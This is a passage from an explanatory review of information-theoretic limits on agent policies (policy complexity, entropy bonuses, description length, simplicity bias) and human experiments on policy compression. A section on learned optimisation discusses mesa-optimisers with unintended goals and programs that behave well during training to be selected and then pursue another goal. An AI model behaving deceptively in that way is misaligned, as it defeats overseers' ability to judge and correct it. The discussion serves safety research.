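| Separate desks, budget approaching zero | 0.333 | 0 bits | 1.585 bits | 1.585 bits |

With a shared desk, an observer who can't see the calls finds the operator steadily easier to predict as her budget shrinks. An observer who can see them finds her harder to predict until the budget reaches 0.174 bits, where she sends 93% of bills and refunds to accounts and each fault has a 50% chance of going there. Below 0.174 bits she becomes easier to predict again, because she sends most faults to accounts as well.

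With separate desks, each bit removed from the budget adds a bit of uncertainty about where the operator will send a given call. The best policy still sends a third of the calls to each desk at any budget above zero, however small. Compression therefore doesn't help an observer who can't see the calls, and it makes the operator steadily harder to predict for one who can. With a budget of about 0.45 bits, the observer who sees the calls is left with 1.135 bits of uncertainty, compared with 0.422 at the original switchboard. At exactly zero bits, sending every call to one desk would earn the same 1/3 as choosing at random, so neither policy is better in theory.

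Leibfried and Grau-Moya (2019) note in *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning* that maximising reward alone leads to deterministic policies. An observer who knows such a policy and sees the state can predict the agent's actions with certainty, so a budget on state information cannot make them more predictable to that observer and may make them less predictable. The budget can improve predictions only for observers who see less than the agent does.

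### What decides between regularity and noise

As the budget approaches zero, the policy approaches the best one for an agent that can't see the state. The best such an agent can do is pick the action with the highest average reward across all states. Its behaviour settles on that action if there is only one, but if several tie, it can end up mixing them.

When several states share a best action, a compressed policy is easier to predict only if one action is better than the others on average. Suppose a switchboard receives four equally common kinds of call, and each of two desks handles two of them. Identifying the call takes 2 bits, but routing it perfectly takes only 1, so the operator can ignore half the information. But the two desks are equally good on average, so her choice approaches a coin toss as her information budget shrinks.

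A simpler policy can also be easier to predict when some states are more common than others, even if no two states share a best action. Suppose it rains on 20% of days, and a commuter follows the best policy her information budget allows. If she is right 90% of the time, she takes her umbrella on 12.5% of days, and an observer who sees the weather has 0.29 bits of uncertainty about whether she will take it. If her budget shrinks until she is wrong on 20% of days, she never takes it, and the observer has no uncertainty left.

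Near-ties behave much like ties. If it rains on 49% of days and the commuter is right on 55% of them, her actions carry only 0.007 bits about the weather. She still takes the umbrella on 40% of days, and an observer who sees the weather has 0.96 bits of uncertainty about her choice. She would stop taking it altogether only if her already tiny information budget fell almost to zero.

Compression therefore makes behaviour regular in tasks where one action is a good default, and noisy in tasks where none is. Arumugam and colleagues report in their survey that algorithms for this problem tend to produce policies with higher entropy when the budget is very small. This is correct for the switchboard with separate desks, but with a shared desk the best policy on a very small budget has almost no entropy.

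Evidence from trained agents is indirect. In *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, Wu and Sims (2026) penalised policy complexity in two small navigation tasks and trained 50 agents at each penalty. They report that simpler policies varied more between training runs, which they link to more diffuse choices. They compared the agents' rewards and did not measure H(A|S) separately. In the graph caption for one task, they instead describe larger variance at higher complexity.

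### Charging for the variety of actions

An agent penalized for H(A) instead of I(S;A) has no incentive to add noise. It maximizes average reward minus λH(A), and some deterministic policy always achieves the maximum. Any noisy policy is equivalent to drawing one of several deterministic policies at random. Its reward is the average of theirs, but its H(A) is at least the average of theirs because entropy is concave. The noisy policy therefore can't score higher than the best deterministic policy in the mixture.

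Strouse and Schwab (2016), in *The deterministic information bottleneck*, worked this out for data compression. They modified the information bottleneck, a method by Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek that sorts data X into labels T while keeping information about another variable, Y. For example, a shop might sort its customers into segments that predict what they buy. The original method penalizes I(X;T), the information the labels carry about the data. Strouse and Schwab instead penalize H(T), the amount of information needed to store the labels, which makes the labels a deterministic function of the data.

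They reached this result by gradually removing the reward for randomness within each state. Translated to actions and rewards, the objective becomes average reward − λ[H(A) − αH(A|S)], where α = 1 gives the ordinary information penalty. As α falls to zero, the agent chooses in each state the action with the highest value of ln P(a) + βQ(s,a). The ln P(a) term favors actions that are already common, which Strouse and Schwab call a "rich-get-richer" scheme.

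Their experiments also show how easily an information penalty leads to randomness. They generated random problems with 256 inputs and 32 categories and solved them with both the original and the deterministic method. I(X;T) is zero whether every input gets the same label or each input is spread evenly over all the labels. In the first runs, the original method consistently produced the even spread when compression was strong, and its labels had more entropy than the data being compressed. Strouse and Schwab suggest that random solutions are easier for the algorithm to find. Starting it near a single label brought its results closer to those of the deterministic method, but the two never quite matched. The deterministic method scored nearly as well as the original on the original's measure, and ran two to five times faster.

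For the operator with a shared desk, a penalty on H(A) produces an abrupt switch between two policies, with nothing in between. Perfect routing earns 1/3 of a unit more reward than sending every call to accounts and has 0.918 bits of action entropy. She therefore routes every call correctly if the penalty is below 0.36 units of reward per bit, and sends every call to accounts if it is higher. An observer who sees the calls can predict her perfectly whatever the penalty.

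A hard limit on H(A) doesn't have this effect. With a limit of 0.5 bits, the operator does best by sending a third of the faults to the engineers at random, which makes her right 78% of the time instead of 67%. *Bottleneck Problems* (2020) states the deterministic method with a hard limit, but it imposes determinism separately, by considering only deterministic functions. It also notes that restricting the number of possible outputs is a simple way to stay within the limit. An agent with only two actions can't have more than 1 bit of action entropy, and it has no reason to randomise between them.

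### The entropy bonus in reinforcement learning

Many reinforcement learning methods reward the agent for being *less* predictable. Maximum-entropy methods add a bonus for H(A|S) to the reward, mainly so that the agent keeps trying different actions and doesn't settle too early on a poor one.

This bonus is closely related to the information penalty. Suppose the agent pays for its divergence from a fixed default that is uniform over |A| actions. The average divergence is

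log₂ |A| − H(A|S).

The first term is a constant, so penalizing this divergence is the same as rewarding the agent for acting randomly. Leibfried and Grau-Moya show that letting the default adapt turns the entropy bonus into a penalty on mutual information. The two objectives differ only in the term −λH(A), which discourages the agent from using a wide variety of actions.

The example of the operator with a shared desk and an unused sales desk shows how much that term matters. Every row below uses a penalty of 0.32 units of reward per bit (β = ln 9).

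| Scheme | Objective | Average reward | H(A\|S) | H(A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | reward + λH(A\|S) | 0.82 | 0.866 bits | 1.301 bits |
| Penalty on state information | reward − λH(A) + λH(A\|S) | 0.90 | 0.422 bits | 0.871 bits |
| Penalty on action entropy | reward − λH(A) | 1 | 0 bits | 0.918 bits |

With the entropy bonus, the operator is harder to predict than an unrestricted one, whether or not the observer sees the calls.

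Her mistakes also follow a different pattern. *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* simulates a task with the same structure as the shared-desk switchboard. An agent with a uniform default chose each wrong action equally often, while an agent with an adapted default tended to err by choosing the action it used most. An observer who knows which action the agent uses most can predict some of its mistakes.

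Measuring information against a uniform default also means counting the bits used to rule out actions the agent never needs. Archer, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues (2021), in *A space of goals*, give the example of a walker on a grid whose goal is always to the north or east, so only two of the four moves are relevant. If the walker follows a fixed rule, its policy uses 2 bits per step relative to a uniform default, but at most 1 bit relative to a default that has adapted to its behaviour.

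Serfilippi, Franceschelli and colleagues (2025) object in *Complexity-Regularized Proximal Policy Optimization* that the standard entropy bonus pushes a policy towards uniform choice whether or not the agent still needs to explore. They multiply the entropy by a measure of how far the policy is from uniform. The product is zero for both deterministic and uniform policies, so the agent gains by avoiding both. This limits randomness, but they say that predictable behaviour isn't their goal.

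### Observers who remember the past

So far the observers have predicted one action at a time. An observer who has watched the agent for a while can also use what it did before. The *entropy rate* measures how much uncertainty remains for such an observer. If X₀, X₁, X₂ and so on are the states the agent passes through, the entropy rate is

lim (1/T) H(X₀, X₁, …, X_T) as T grows,

which is the average new uncertainty per time step. When the next state depends only on the current state and action, and the policy is fixed, this equals the average entropy of the next state for someone who knows the current one. Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, use it as their measure of predictability, because standard methods of inference find a process with a lower entropy rate easier to predict.

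An agent can seem unpredictable at a single moment but be easy to predict from its previous step. In an example adapted from Jarne Ornia and colleagues, a guard walks back and forth between two gates and very rarely stays where he is. Someone who arrives at a random moment has 1 bit of uncertainty about which gate he is at, while someone who saw him a step ago has almost none.

The guard's policy complexity depends on how we name his actions. If they are "go to the north gate" and "go to the south gate", he needs about 1 bit per step to choose correctly. If they are "cross over" and "stay", he almost always does the same thing and needs practically none. The entropy rate is the same either way, because it depends only on where he goes.

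The entropy rate also includes randomness that doesn't come from the agent. A ferry pilot who always steers the same way from the same position will still drift unpredictably in gusty weather, and may have to choose calmer water to be predictable. A deterministic policy therefore doesn't guarantee a low entropy rate, although Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that some deterministic policy achieves the lowest possible rate.

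In *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control*, You, Wang and Liu (2025) instead penalise the entropy of the agent's whole sequence of actions for an observer who also sees a summary of each state. They prefer this to limiting mutual information because agents that use less state information perform worse. The operator with a shared desk could route every call perfectly and incur no penalty, since her actions follow from the calls.

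The same is true of any deterministic policy based on those summaries, however intricate it is, so the penalty as defined removes noise without making the rule simpler. You and colleagues report regular, repetitive gaits in simulated robots, which probably result partly from how the method estimates the entropy. A neural network predicts each action from the previous action and the summaries of the states before and after it, and the agent loses reward when the prediction is poor. Repetitive movements are easier to predict. The method is built on soft actor-critic, a maximum-entropy algorithm, and keeps its entropy bonus, so the agent loses reward for unpredictable sequences of actions but earns a bonus for randomness in each action.

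## Theory: limits on the length of a policy's description

A limit on description length caps the number of bits needed to write down what the agent would do in every state, so it applies to the agent's rule itself, unlike a penalty on noisy actions.

Suppose an agent moves around an 8×8 grid and can go up, down, left or right from each cell. A table listing its move in each cell takes 2 bits per cell, or 128 bits. "Always go up" is much shorter, and so is "always go up, except in these three cells". Each exception adds 7.6 bits in a simple code that names the cell (6 bits) and one of the three other moves (1.6 bits).

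An exception adds those 7.6 bits to the policy's description however rarely the agent visits the cell. If the agent almost never goes there, the exception adds almost nothing to policy complexity, which is an average over decisions.

### Kolmogorov complexity

That code works well for policies with one usual move but wastes bits on a chequerboard pattern. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't require a separate code for each kind of pattern. It is the length in bits of the shortest program, in a fixed general-purpose programming language, that outputs the object (here, the table of moves) and then stops.

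The choice of programming language changes a policy's complexity by at most the length of an interpreter, because a program written in one language will run in another if an interpreter is put in front of it. That difference is negligible for a table of a billion moves, but it can easily exceed the 128 bits for the small grid.

No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every object. If one could, a second program could use it to check all possible tables in order and print the first one with a complexity above some huge threshold, say a trillion bits. The second program would contain only the first program's code, a few extra instructions and the threshold, which together would take far less than a trillion bits. It would therefore be a short program for a table that has no short program, which is a contradiction. Trying every short program in turn doesn't work either, because some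 never stop and there is no general way to tell which.

Moskovitz, Kao and colleagues (2022), in *Minimum Description Length Control*, note that calculating a policy's description length is impossible in all but the simplest cases, so researchers use substitutes. Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, use a standard file compressor to reward agents for compressible sequences of actions. Others penalise the information in a network's weights, or adapt a language model by changing only a few of its parameters.

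### Most policies have no short description

The grid allows 4⁶⁴ = 2¹²⁸ deterministic policies, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Only 2²¹ − 1 = 2,097,151 strings have 20 bits or fewer, and each describes at most one policy, so fewer than one policy in 10³² has a description that short. By the same count, fewer than one in a thousand has a description under 118 bits, so hardly any policy has a description even 10% shorter than its table. Changing the description language changes which policies have short descriptions, but it can't raise their number above this limit.

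This count limits how often an observer can mispredict the agent. Suppose she knows the description language and the 20-bit limit, and can list every deterministic policy within it. In each new cell, she predicts the move that the largest number of remaining candidates would make, then crosses out the candidates that would have moved differently from the agent. Each time she is wrong, she eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates, so she can't be wrong more than 20 times. This holds even on a grid with a million cells, where she could be wrong in every cell if there were no limit.

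But she has to run about two million programs to do this, and with a limit of 100 bits there would be more than 10³⁰. If the language allows programs that never stop, she may not be able to finish.

### Trading reward against length

An agent could face a penalty for the length of its policy's description, just as the switchboard operator did for state information. With a penalty of 0.01 units of reward per bit, the agent on the grid should make an exception only if it raises the reward by more than 0.076.

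The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, applies this kind of trade-off to data. It selects the model M that minimises L(M) + L(D|M), where L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the model and L(D|M) is the number needed to encode the data D using the model. If the data are the moves in the table with three exceptions, the model "always go up" takes few bits to describe, and the exceptions take another 23 bits.

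Moskovitz, Kao and colleagues adapted the principle to reinforcement learning. Their agent has a control policy π, which chooses its actions, and a default policy π₀, which summarises what has worked across several tasks. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, write the objective as

average reward − λ[L(π₀) + L(π|π₀)].

L(π|π₀) is the KL divergence of the control policy from the default, so it belongs to the third kind of budget. Only L(π₀) is a description length. To approximate it, the method adds random noise to the weights of the default's network and penalises low noise. If the network still works when a weight has a lot of noise, that weight carries little information.

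In one test, Moskovitz, Kao and colleagues trained agents to reach goals in two of four connected rooms, then moved the goals to the other two. The default policy learned to ignore the goal and typically headed for the nearest door, which helps wherever the goal is. Over ten runs, these agents adapted to the new rooms faster than agents whose default had no length penalty, which had overfitted to the first goals.

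The length penalty makes the default policy simple, but the control policy can override the default. In a simulation by Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues, a signal indicated which of two goals the agent should reach, and one goal came up more often. The agent went to the indicated goal when its control network was intact, but always went to the more common one when the researchers disabled that network. They value the limit on complexity because it helps the agent generalise, and they present the control policy as a way around that limit. An observer who knows only the default will therefore mispredict the agent whenever the task calls for something else.

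### Do neural networks favour short descriptions anyway?

*Learning Options via Compression* (2022) uses a similar two-part objective but doesn't directly minimise the model's description length, because the complexity of a neural network is hard to calculate. It relies instead on evidence that deep learning already tends towards simple solutions (simplicity bias).

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied it in a problem exactly as large as the grid. Their networks assigned 0 or 1 to each of the 128 possible 7-bit inputs, which allows 2¹²⁸ functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so a function picked at random is almost certain to be complex. But when the researchers set the weights at random, the probability of getting any particular function fell roughly as 2^(−K). The two effects nearly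 cancelled out, and the networks produced simple and complex functions about equally often. (They estimated complexity with a Lempel-Ziv measure, which is based on the same idea as common file compressors.)

They then trained networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. There are 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the rest. Networks with the usual bias did well when the true function was simple. When the researchers weakened the bias by drawing the starting weights from a wider distribution, the networks did much worse on simple targets, even though the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one. All the networks did badly on very complex targets. The journal version, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), says that the bias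 *exactly* counteracts the growth in the number of functions.

These experiments are good evidence that a learner can favour compressible functions without any explicit penalty. However, the networks were classifiers trained on fixed data, whereas an agent's policy affects the data it learns from.

Researchers disagree about where the bias comes from and how useful it is. Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, point out that untrained networks have it too, so the training algorithm can't be the whole explanation. *SimBa* (2024) therefore builds it into reinforcement learning networks through their architecture. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, found several tasks where the bias of standard networks hurt performance. Networks did better on these tasks when they also learned their activation function, the formula each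 unit applies to its input. For image classification, the standard bias was close to the best available.

A simple rule may also be the wrong one. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a simple solution to a hard problem probably depends on superficial features that won't be reliable elsewhere. For example, a network might use a simple rule that identifies cows by the grass behind them, but anyone who thinks it recognises cows will wrongly expect it to identify one on a beach. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, prove that the features of certain small networks cluster around a few directions early in training, however many units the network has. For some data, this bias towards simplicity gets stronger later in training.

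Some of this research measures simplicity by something other than description length. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) lists earlier measures, such as how close the boundary between two classes is to a straight line, and proposes one based on frequency, meaning how rapidly the output varies with the input. A fine chequerboard varies very rapidly, so it is complex by this measure, even though a program of a few instructions can draw it.

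### Four policies compared

The table below compares policies by their policy complexity, description length and conditional action entropy on a 1,000 × 1,000 grid whose cells the agent visits equally often. Under the last policy, the nth digit of π in base 4 determines the move in cell n, with the digits 0 to 3 standing for the four moves.

| Policy | Policy complexity I(S;A) | Description length | Uncertainty if the observer sees the state, H(A\|S) |
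|---|---|---|---|
| Always go up | 0 bits | Very short | 0 bits |
| Move at random every time | 0 bits | Very short, given a source of random numbers | 2 bits |
| Follow a table filled in once at random | 2 bits | About 2 million bits | 0 bits |
| Follow the digits of π | About 2 bits | A few thousand bits at most | 0 bits |

A description limit of 10,000 bits rules out only the random table. A state-information budget of 1 bit rules out the random table and the π policy. Neither limit rules out moving at random, the only one of the four policies that an observer can't predict from the rule and the cell.

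Someone who watches the moves without knowing the rule would find the π policy as unpredictable as the random table. A file compressor can't shrink either list of moves much below 2 million bits, so compressed size, a common substitute for description length, would wrongly make the two policies look equally complex.

### Short programs that search

The π policy is artificial, but training might also produce short programs with elaborate behaviour. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argue that pressure to compress a policy can favour a program that searches for actions that score well on an internal goal. They call such a program a mesa-optimiser, and the training process that finds it the base optimiser.

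The main example is a program that receives a maze and must output a path through it. If the maze has 1,000 junctions with two exits each, writing down the route could take 1,000 bits. A general procedure for finding paths is the same length however large the maze is, so a strong enough preference for short programs would select it even if training used only one maze. The program could then solve mazes that weren't used in training.

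They make a related argument about varied environments. Suppose training can supply P bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration, and there are N situations that need completely different policies. Building a program that can do x bits of searching for itself uses up f(x) of the P bits, and training spreads the rest over the N situations. Each situation then receives

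(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total. As an illustration, let P be 1,000 and f(x) be 10x. With five situations the total is 200 − x, so it is best not to build in any search. With 20 situations it is 50 + x/2, so it is best to spend everything on search, which doubles the total from 50 bits to 100.

The goal inside the program may differ from the one its designers intended. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Go to the door" and "go to something red" produce the same behaviour in training, but different behaviour once the doors are blue and other objects are red. An observer who has only seen the agent in training can't tell which goal it has, and may make confident but wrong predictions about what it will do in the new mazes.

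This is a serious objection to the idea that a short policy must produce simple behaviour, but it doesn't show that compression usually leads to search. A short program can also be a simple rule of thumb. For example, a walker who follows the rule "keep your left hand on the wall" will reach the exit of any maze whose walls are all connected to the outer wall. The route may not be the shortest, but the rule requires no search or internal goal.

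Hubinger and colleagues are unsure how strongly realistic training methods select for mesa-optimisers. Most training methods improve a network in small steps, so they can find a search procedure only if partly built versions of it also perform well. Mingard and colleagues' experiments support the premise that networks favour compressed functions, but they didn't test whether any of those functions searched for ways to achieve a goal.

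### Minimal circuits

A penalty on length favours search, but searching takes time, so a penalty on computation might cancel that advantage. Hubinger and colleagues conjecture that the smallest circuit that solves a problem can't be a mesa-optimiser. A circuit here is a network of logic gates without loops, so every step of a calculation needs its own gates.

Paul Christiano had asked a similar question about deceptive programs, which behave well in training because that gets them selected, and then pursue another goal. He argued that the simplest program for a complex enough task could be deceptive, because many powerful search programs are short, most simple goals are not the intended one, and a program with the wrong goal may still gain from performing well until training ends. But a deceptive program also has to keep checking whether it is still in training. An honest program can skip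 this check, so the fastest solution might be honest.

Hubinger's reply in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* is that the fastest solution may still be deceptive in some cases. His argument has three steps:

1. Assume there is a set of tasks that the smallest circuit solves by searching for a good policy and then running it. The tasks might be of the form "classify this image using this training data".
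2. Assume that for at least one of these tasks, the search finds a deceptive policy.
3. Combine the tasks into one large task that begins by drawing one of them at random. The smallest circuit for the large task is the same circuit as before, so it behaves deceptively whenever that one task comes up.

The penalty on computation applies only to the search for a policy, so the fastest search may not find the policy that runs fastest.

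One commenter objected that the proof never uses any property of deception and would work equally well for any other behaviour. In their view, it shows only that a question about a set of tasks is equivalent to a question about a single task. Another doubted the first assumption, arguing that people use machine learning because they don't know the answer, but the smallest circuit could have the answer built in, which is faster than a search.

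Hubinger replied that built-in answers need more gates as the number of tasks grows, while a learning procedure stays the same size. For instance, following the slope downhill is hard to beat as a way to find the lowest point of any of a very large number of curves. The reader accepted that a plain table would do worse in such cases but still expected good rules of thumb to beat a general search. The argument therefore depends on the proof's assumption that search is sometimes the way to solve a realistic set of tasks with the least computation. Hubinger concludes only that a penalty on computing time can't be a complete solution, and he leaves open whether it could be part of one.

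### Predicting behaviour from a description

An observer with a complete description of a deterministic policy can work out what it will do in any state. If she knows the π rule, she can predict every move on the grid, including moves from cells the agent has never visited. She can therefore predict more than she could from a long record of the agent's past moves.

However, it is possible to know that a short description exists without having it. The developers of a neural network, for example, have its weights, which may number in the billions. Even if a much shorter program would produce the same behaviour, no general method is guaranteed to find the shortest one.

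The observer also needs enough computing power to run the program. A program that plays perfect chess by following every line of play to the end would fit on a few pages. But as Simon's estimate showed, chess allows far too many continuations for anyone to calculate the program's opening move this way. Someone who knew the program's goal could still predict, almost with certainty, that they would lose to it.

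## Experiments with people and animals

Theory gives the best policy for each budget of state information, but people and animals may not follow it. In most experiments that test this, a participant sees one of a few pictures, presses a key and finds out whether the choice earned a reward. The pictures are the states and the keys are the actions, so researchers can estimate how many bits of information each keypress carries about the picture.

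### Estimating policy complexity from choices

Researchers count how often each participant pressed each key for each picture, convert the counts into probabilities and calculate I(S;A). They then compute the task's reward-complexity frontier and compare each participant's earnings with it. A participant below the frontier could have earned more with the same amount of state information.

Raw counts overestimate policy complexity when there are few trials. Suppose a participant ignores which of three pictures she sees and presses one of three keys at random. Her true policy complexity is zero, but by chance she will press one key slightly more often for one of the pictures, which raises the estimate above zero. Over 90 trials, the error averages about 0.03 bits. With six pictures, seven keys and 96 trials, it averages about a quarter of a bit.

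The main studies of people deal with this by using a method from Marcus Hutter. It combines the counts with a prior assumption about how evenly the choices are spread, then averages the mutual information over all the policies that could have produced those counts. The estimate depends on the prior. When the psychologist Samuel Gershman tried priors that favoured more even choices, some participants appeared to lie above the frontier, which is impossible. Differences between conditions are therefore more reliable than the exact number of bits. In some experiments the counts also include trials on which people were still learning, so part of what looks like random choice may be learning.

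### Three tasks with three pictures and three keys

In *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, Lucy Lai and Gershman (2024) tested the theory's predictions with tasks designed for the purpose, whereas earlier work had reanalysed existing data. They recruited 200 people online and preregistered their analyses. Everyone did three tasks in random order, each with a control condition and a test condition. Each task used three pictures and three keys, and participants normally had two seconds to respond.

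The table shows the change in behaviour from the control condition to the test condition as Cohen's d, which here is the average change within a person divided by the standard deviation of those changes. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| What the test condition changed | Policy complexity | Average reward | Uncertainty given the picture, H(A\|S) | Response time |
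|---|---|---|---|---|
| One picture appeared three times as often as the others | No clear change | Up, 0.34 | Down, 0.40 | Down, 0.36 |
| One key was right for all three pictures | Down, 0.20 | Up, 0.89 | Down, 0.70 | Down, 0.50 |
| Time limit of one second instead of two | Down, 0.50 | Down, 0.49 | Up, 0.39 | Down, 0.88 |

In the first task, each picture had one best key and two equally poor ones. When one picture made up 60% of trials, its best key became the default. As predicted, people who got a rare picture wrong pressed that key more often than the other poor one. The effects were small, with a d of 0.25 for one rare picture and 0.15 for the other. The preference was absent when all the pictures were equally common. Participants also earned more in the test condition without using more state information, as the theory predicts, but they had 150 trials there instead of 90, and the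 extra practice may have helped.

The second task changed which keys were correct. In the control condition, each picture had its own correct key. In the test condition, one key was correct for all three pictures, and two of the pictures also had a second key that was just as good. For those two pictures, participants preferred the shared key (d = 0.31 and 0.34).

Pressing the shared key every time would have earned the full reward with zero bits of state information. An ideal agent with any penalty for using information would have done that, but average policy complexity fell only slightly. Many participants kept distinguishing between states even though this earned them no extra reward. They had to discover the shared key by trial and error, which may explain part of this.

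In the third task, as in the shared-desk switchboard, two pictures shared a key and the third had its own. With only one second to respond, participants pressed the shared key more often for the third picture (d = 0.32), but they did not reliably make more errors on the other two. Their mistakes therefore became easier to predict, but their choices as a whole became harder to predict for an observer who could see the picture, as the operator's did at first when her budget shrank.

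The correlation between people's bias and their policy complexity was only −0.18 in the first task, which accounts for about 3% of the differences between people. In the second it was −0.82, which accounts for about two-thirds. The two measures are not independent, because both come from the same keypresses. For example, anyone who presses one key all the time has a large bias and zero complexity. Lai and Gershman reply that the relationship is not automatic, because someone who chooses at random also has low complexity but no bias.

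In the first two tasks, a stronger bias was associated with a larger gain in reward only among people with low policy complexity. For them, the correlation was 0.32 in the first task and 0.79 in the second. Under time pressure, people whose complexity fell more tended to show a larger increase in shared-key errors (r = −0.63).

Lai and Gershman also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which 40 people learned sets of pictures of different sizes. When participants made errors, they favoured the more common of the wrong keys at every set size. The bias grew slightly with the number of pictures, but not steadily, and the experiment was not designed to measure it.

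### Habit and working memory as rival explanations

Psychologists had long known that people and animals tend to repeat actions whether or not those actions are still rewarded, which they call perseveration. In 2020 Gershman proposed that perseveration follows from a limit on policy complexity, since the best policy under such a limit favours actions that the agent already takes often.

He tested the idea on two existing data sets. In one, 91 people learned which of three keys went with each of three or six pictures. The other came from 1,000 players of an online game with 32 possible states. The correlation between the reward people earned and the maximum available at their level of complexity was 0.91 for the learning task and 0.96 for the game. These correlations alone are weak support, because paying more attention to the state raises the reward under almost any sensible theory.

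A more demanding test used the exact form of the policy, which adds the logarithm of the default to βQ(s,a) with a weight of exactly 1. Ordinary models of habit also include a tendency to repeat, but they let its weight take any value. When Gershman estimated the weight for each person, it fell between 0.5 and 1.5 for 89% of people in the learning task and 96% in the game. A model with the weight fixed at 1 also beat one that left it free. However, he estimated the default from the last five trials only, so the results are better evidence about recent repetition than about preferences built up over a whole task.

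Working memory offers another explanation of limited performance. Anne Collins and Michael Frank found that people learn more slowly when they have more pictures to remember. Their model combines a slow reinforcement learner with a working memory. The working memory stores the result of a single trial perfectly, but it holds only a few pictures and soon forgets them. With more pictures, people have to rely more on the slow learner.

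We can't tell which account is right from the number of pictures alone. *A rate-distortion theory analysis of human bounded rational learning* reports that a model with a penalty on policy complexity fits Collins and Frank's data about as well as their own models do. But in *The Reward-Complexity Trade-off in Schizophrenia*, Gershman and Lai found that their policy-compression model learned more slowly than people and levelled off at a lower score, especially with few pictures, where a memory that needs only one trial should help most.

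The tasks with shared keys and unequal picture frequencies distinguish better between the accounts. Lai and Gershman compared policy compression with a working-memory model and with standard reinforcement learning. Neither of the other models explains why people would prefer the common key when another was equally good, or rely on it more under time pressure. Both also predicted that people with more complex policies would respond faster, but those people responded more slowly, with correlations between policy complexity and response time of 0.51 to 0.67 across the tasks and conditions.

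These results count against the two rivals as specified, but they don't rule out a hybrid. The working-memory model could learn less from errors than from successes, which produces some repetition, but it had no habit term to raise the probability of a common key across all pictures. Adding one might reproduce the bias without any penalty on information. The statistical comparison also couldn't reliably distinguish between the five versions of policy compression that Lai and Gershman tried, so they chose among them by how well simulated learning matched people's.

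### Fixed capacity or adjustable cost

If people had a fixed capacity and always used all of it, their policy complexity would be the same in every task that could make use of that capacity. Some early results fit this prediction. In Lai and Gershman's experiment, average complexity was about the same in all three control conditions, and individuals' scores correlated moderately across tasks (0.43 to 0.57). That could reflect a stable capacity or a stable willingness to make an effort.

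Gershman and Lai studied 49 patients with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder and 36 healthy people, who learned sets of two to six pictures. Policy complexity didn't rise steadily with set size in either group. A fixed capacity implies a lower β for larger sets, but a model with a constant β fitted the choices better. The predicted difference in β, about 0.04, was too small for their experiment to settle the question.

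People may use less than their full capacity in order to respond faster. Lai and Gershman assume that people store their policies in a compressed code, where common actions have short codewords, and read it at a constant number of bits per second, so more complex policies take longer to carry out. The 2024 conference paper *An information-theoretic perspective on speed-accuracy trade-offs and set-size effects* still included a fixed capacity in its account.

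Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025), in *Quantifying the Cost of Context Sensitivity in Decision-Making*, instead asked how much state information people choose to use. In most of their experiments, the best choice maximises

(average reward − mental cost) / (response time + gap between trials).

A longer gap between trials makes careful choices more worthwhile. Suppose a hasty choice takes half a second and earns 0.5 on average, while a careful one takes a second and earns 0.7. With no gap, hasty choices earn 1 per second and careful ones earn 0.7. With a two-second gap, hasty choices earn 0.20 per second and careful ones earn 0.23.

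Of the four experiments, the first varied the gap between trials, the next two varied the number of pictures, and the last varied the reward. Liu and colleagues compared models with no mental cost, a cost proportional to I(S;A), and a quadratic cost of θ₁I(S;A) + θ₂I(S;A)². The scores below measure how well each model predicted data left out of the fit, with higher scores being better.

| What varied | People analysed | No mental cost | Proportional cost | Quadratic cost |
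|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of 0, 0.5 or 2 seconds | 97 | −403.7 | 133.9 | 161.8 |
| 2, 4 or 6 pictures | 99 | −417.6 | −141.6 | −104.8 |
| 2, 6 or 7 pictures | 153 | −862.0 | −256.3 | −222.4 |
| Top reward of 0.025 or 2.5 US cents | 119 | −520.4 | −276.1 | −149.3 |

People used more complex policies when the gaps were longer, when there were more pictures and when the reward was higher. In every experiment they tended to use less state information than the reward alone would justify, so they behaved as if using information also took mental effort. The quadratic version fitted best each time.

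With a quadratic penalty on policy complexity, the penalty for each additional bit rises as the agent uses more. This marginal penalty is the derivative of the total, θ₁ + 2θ₂I(S;A). If θ₁ is 0.1 and θ₂ is 0.2, for example, it is 0.18 units of reward per bit at a complexity of 0.2 bits, and 0.5 at 1 bit. The agent's best policy still lies on the same frontier, but λ is no longer constant.

Someone who seems limited to one bit may therefore be unable to process more, or may stop because the next bit would take more effort than the extra reward is worth. Liu and colleagues accept that the brain must have a hard limit, but they argue that it is difficult to find because the effort keeps rising and people may stop well short of the limit. They call the resulting plateau a "soft ceiling". Average complexity still increased between six and seven pictures, so their participants hadn't reached it.

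The evidence that information has some mental cost is stronger than the evidence for the exact shape of that cost. Liu and colleagues preregistered their behavioural predictions but not their models of cost. The quadratic cost had its largest advantage over the proportional one in the experiment on rewards, where the model also needed an extra assumption. In the low-reward condition, good choices could earn less than a cent more in total than bad ones, so someone who cared only about money should have ignored the pictures. Participants didn't ignore them, so the researchers assumed that being right was itself worth 75% of the high reward.

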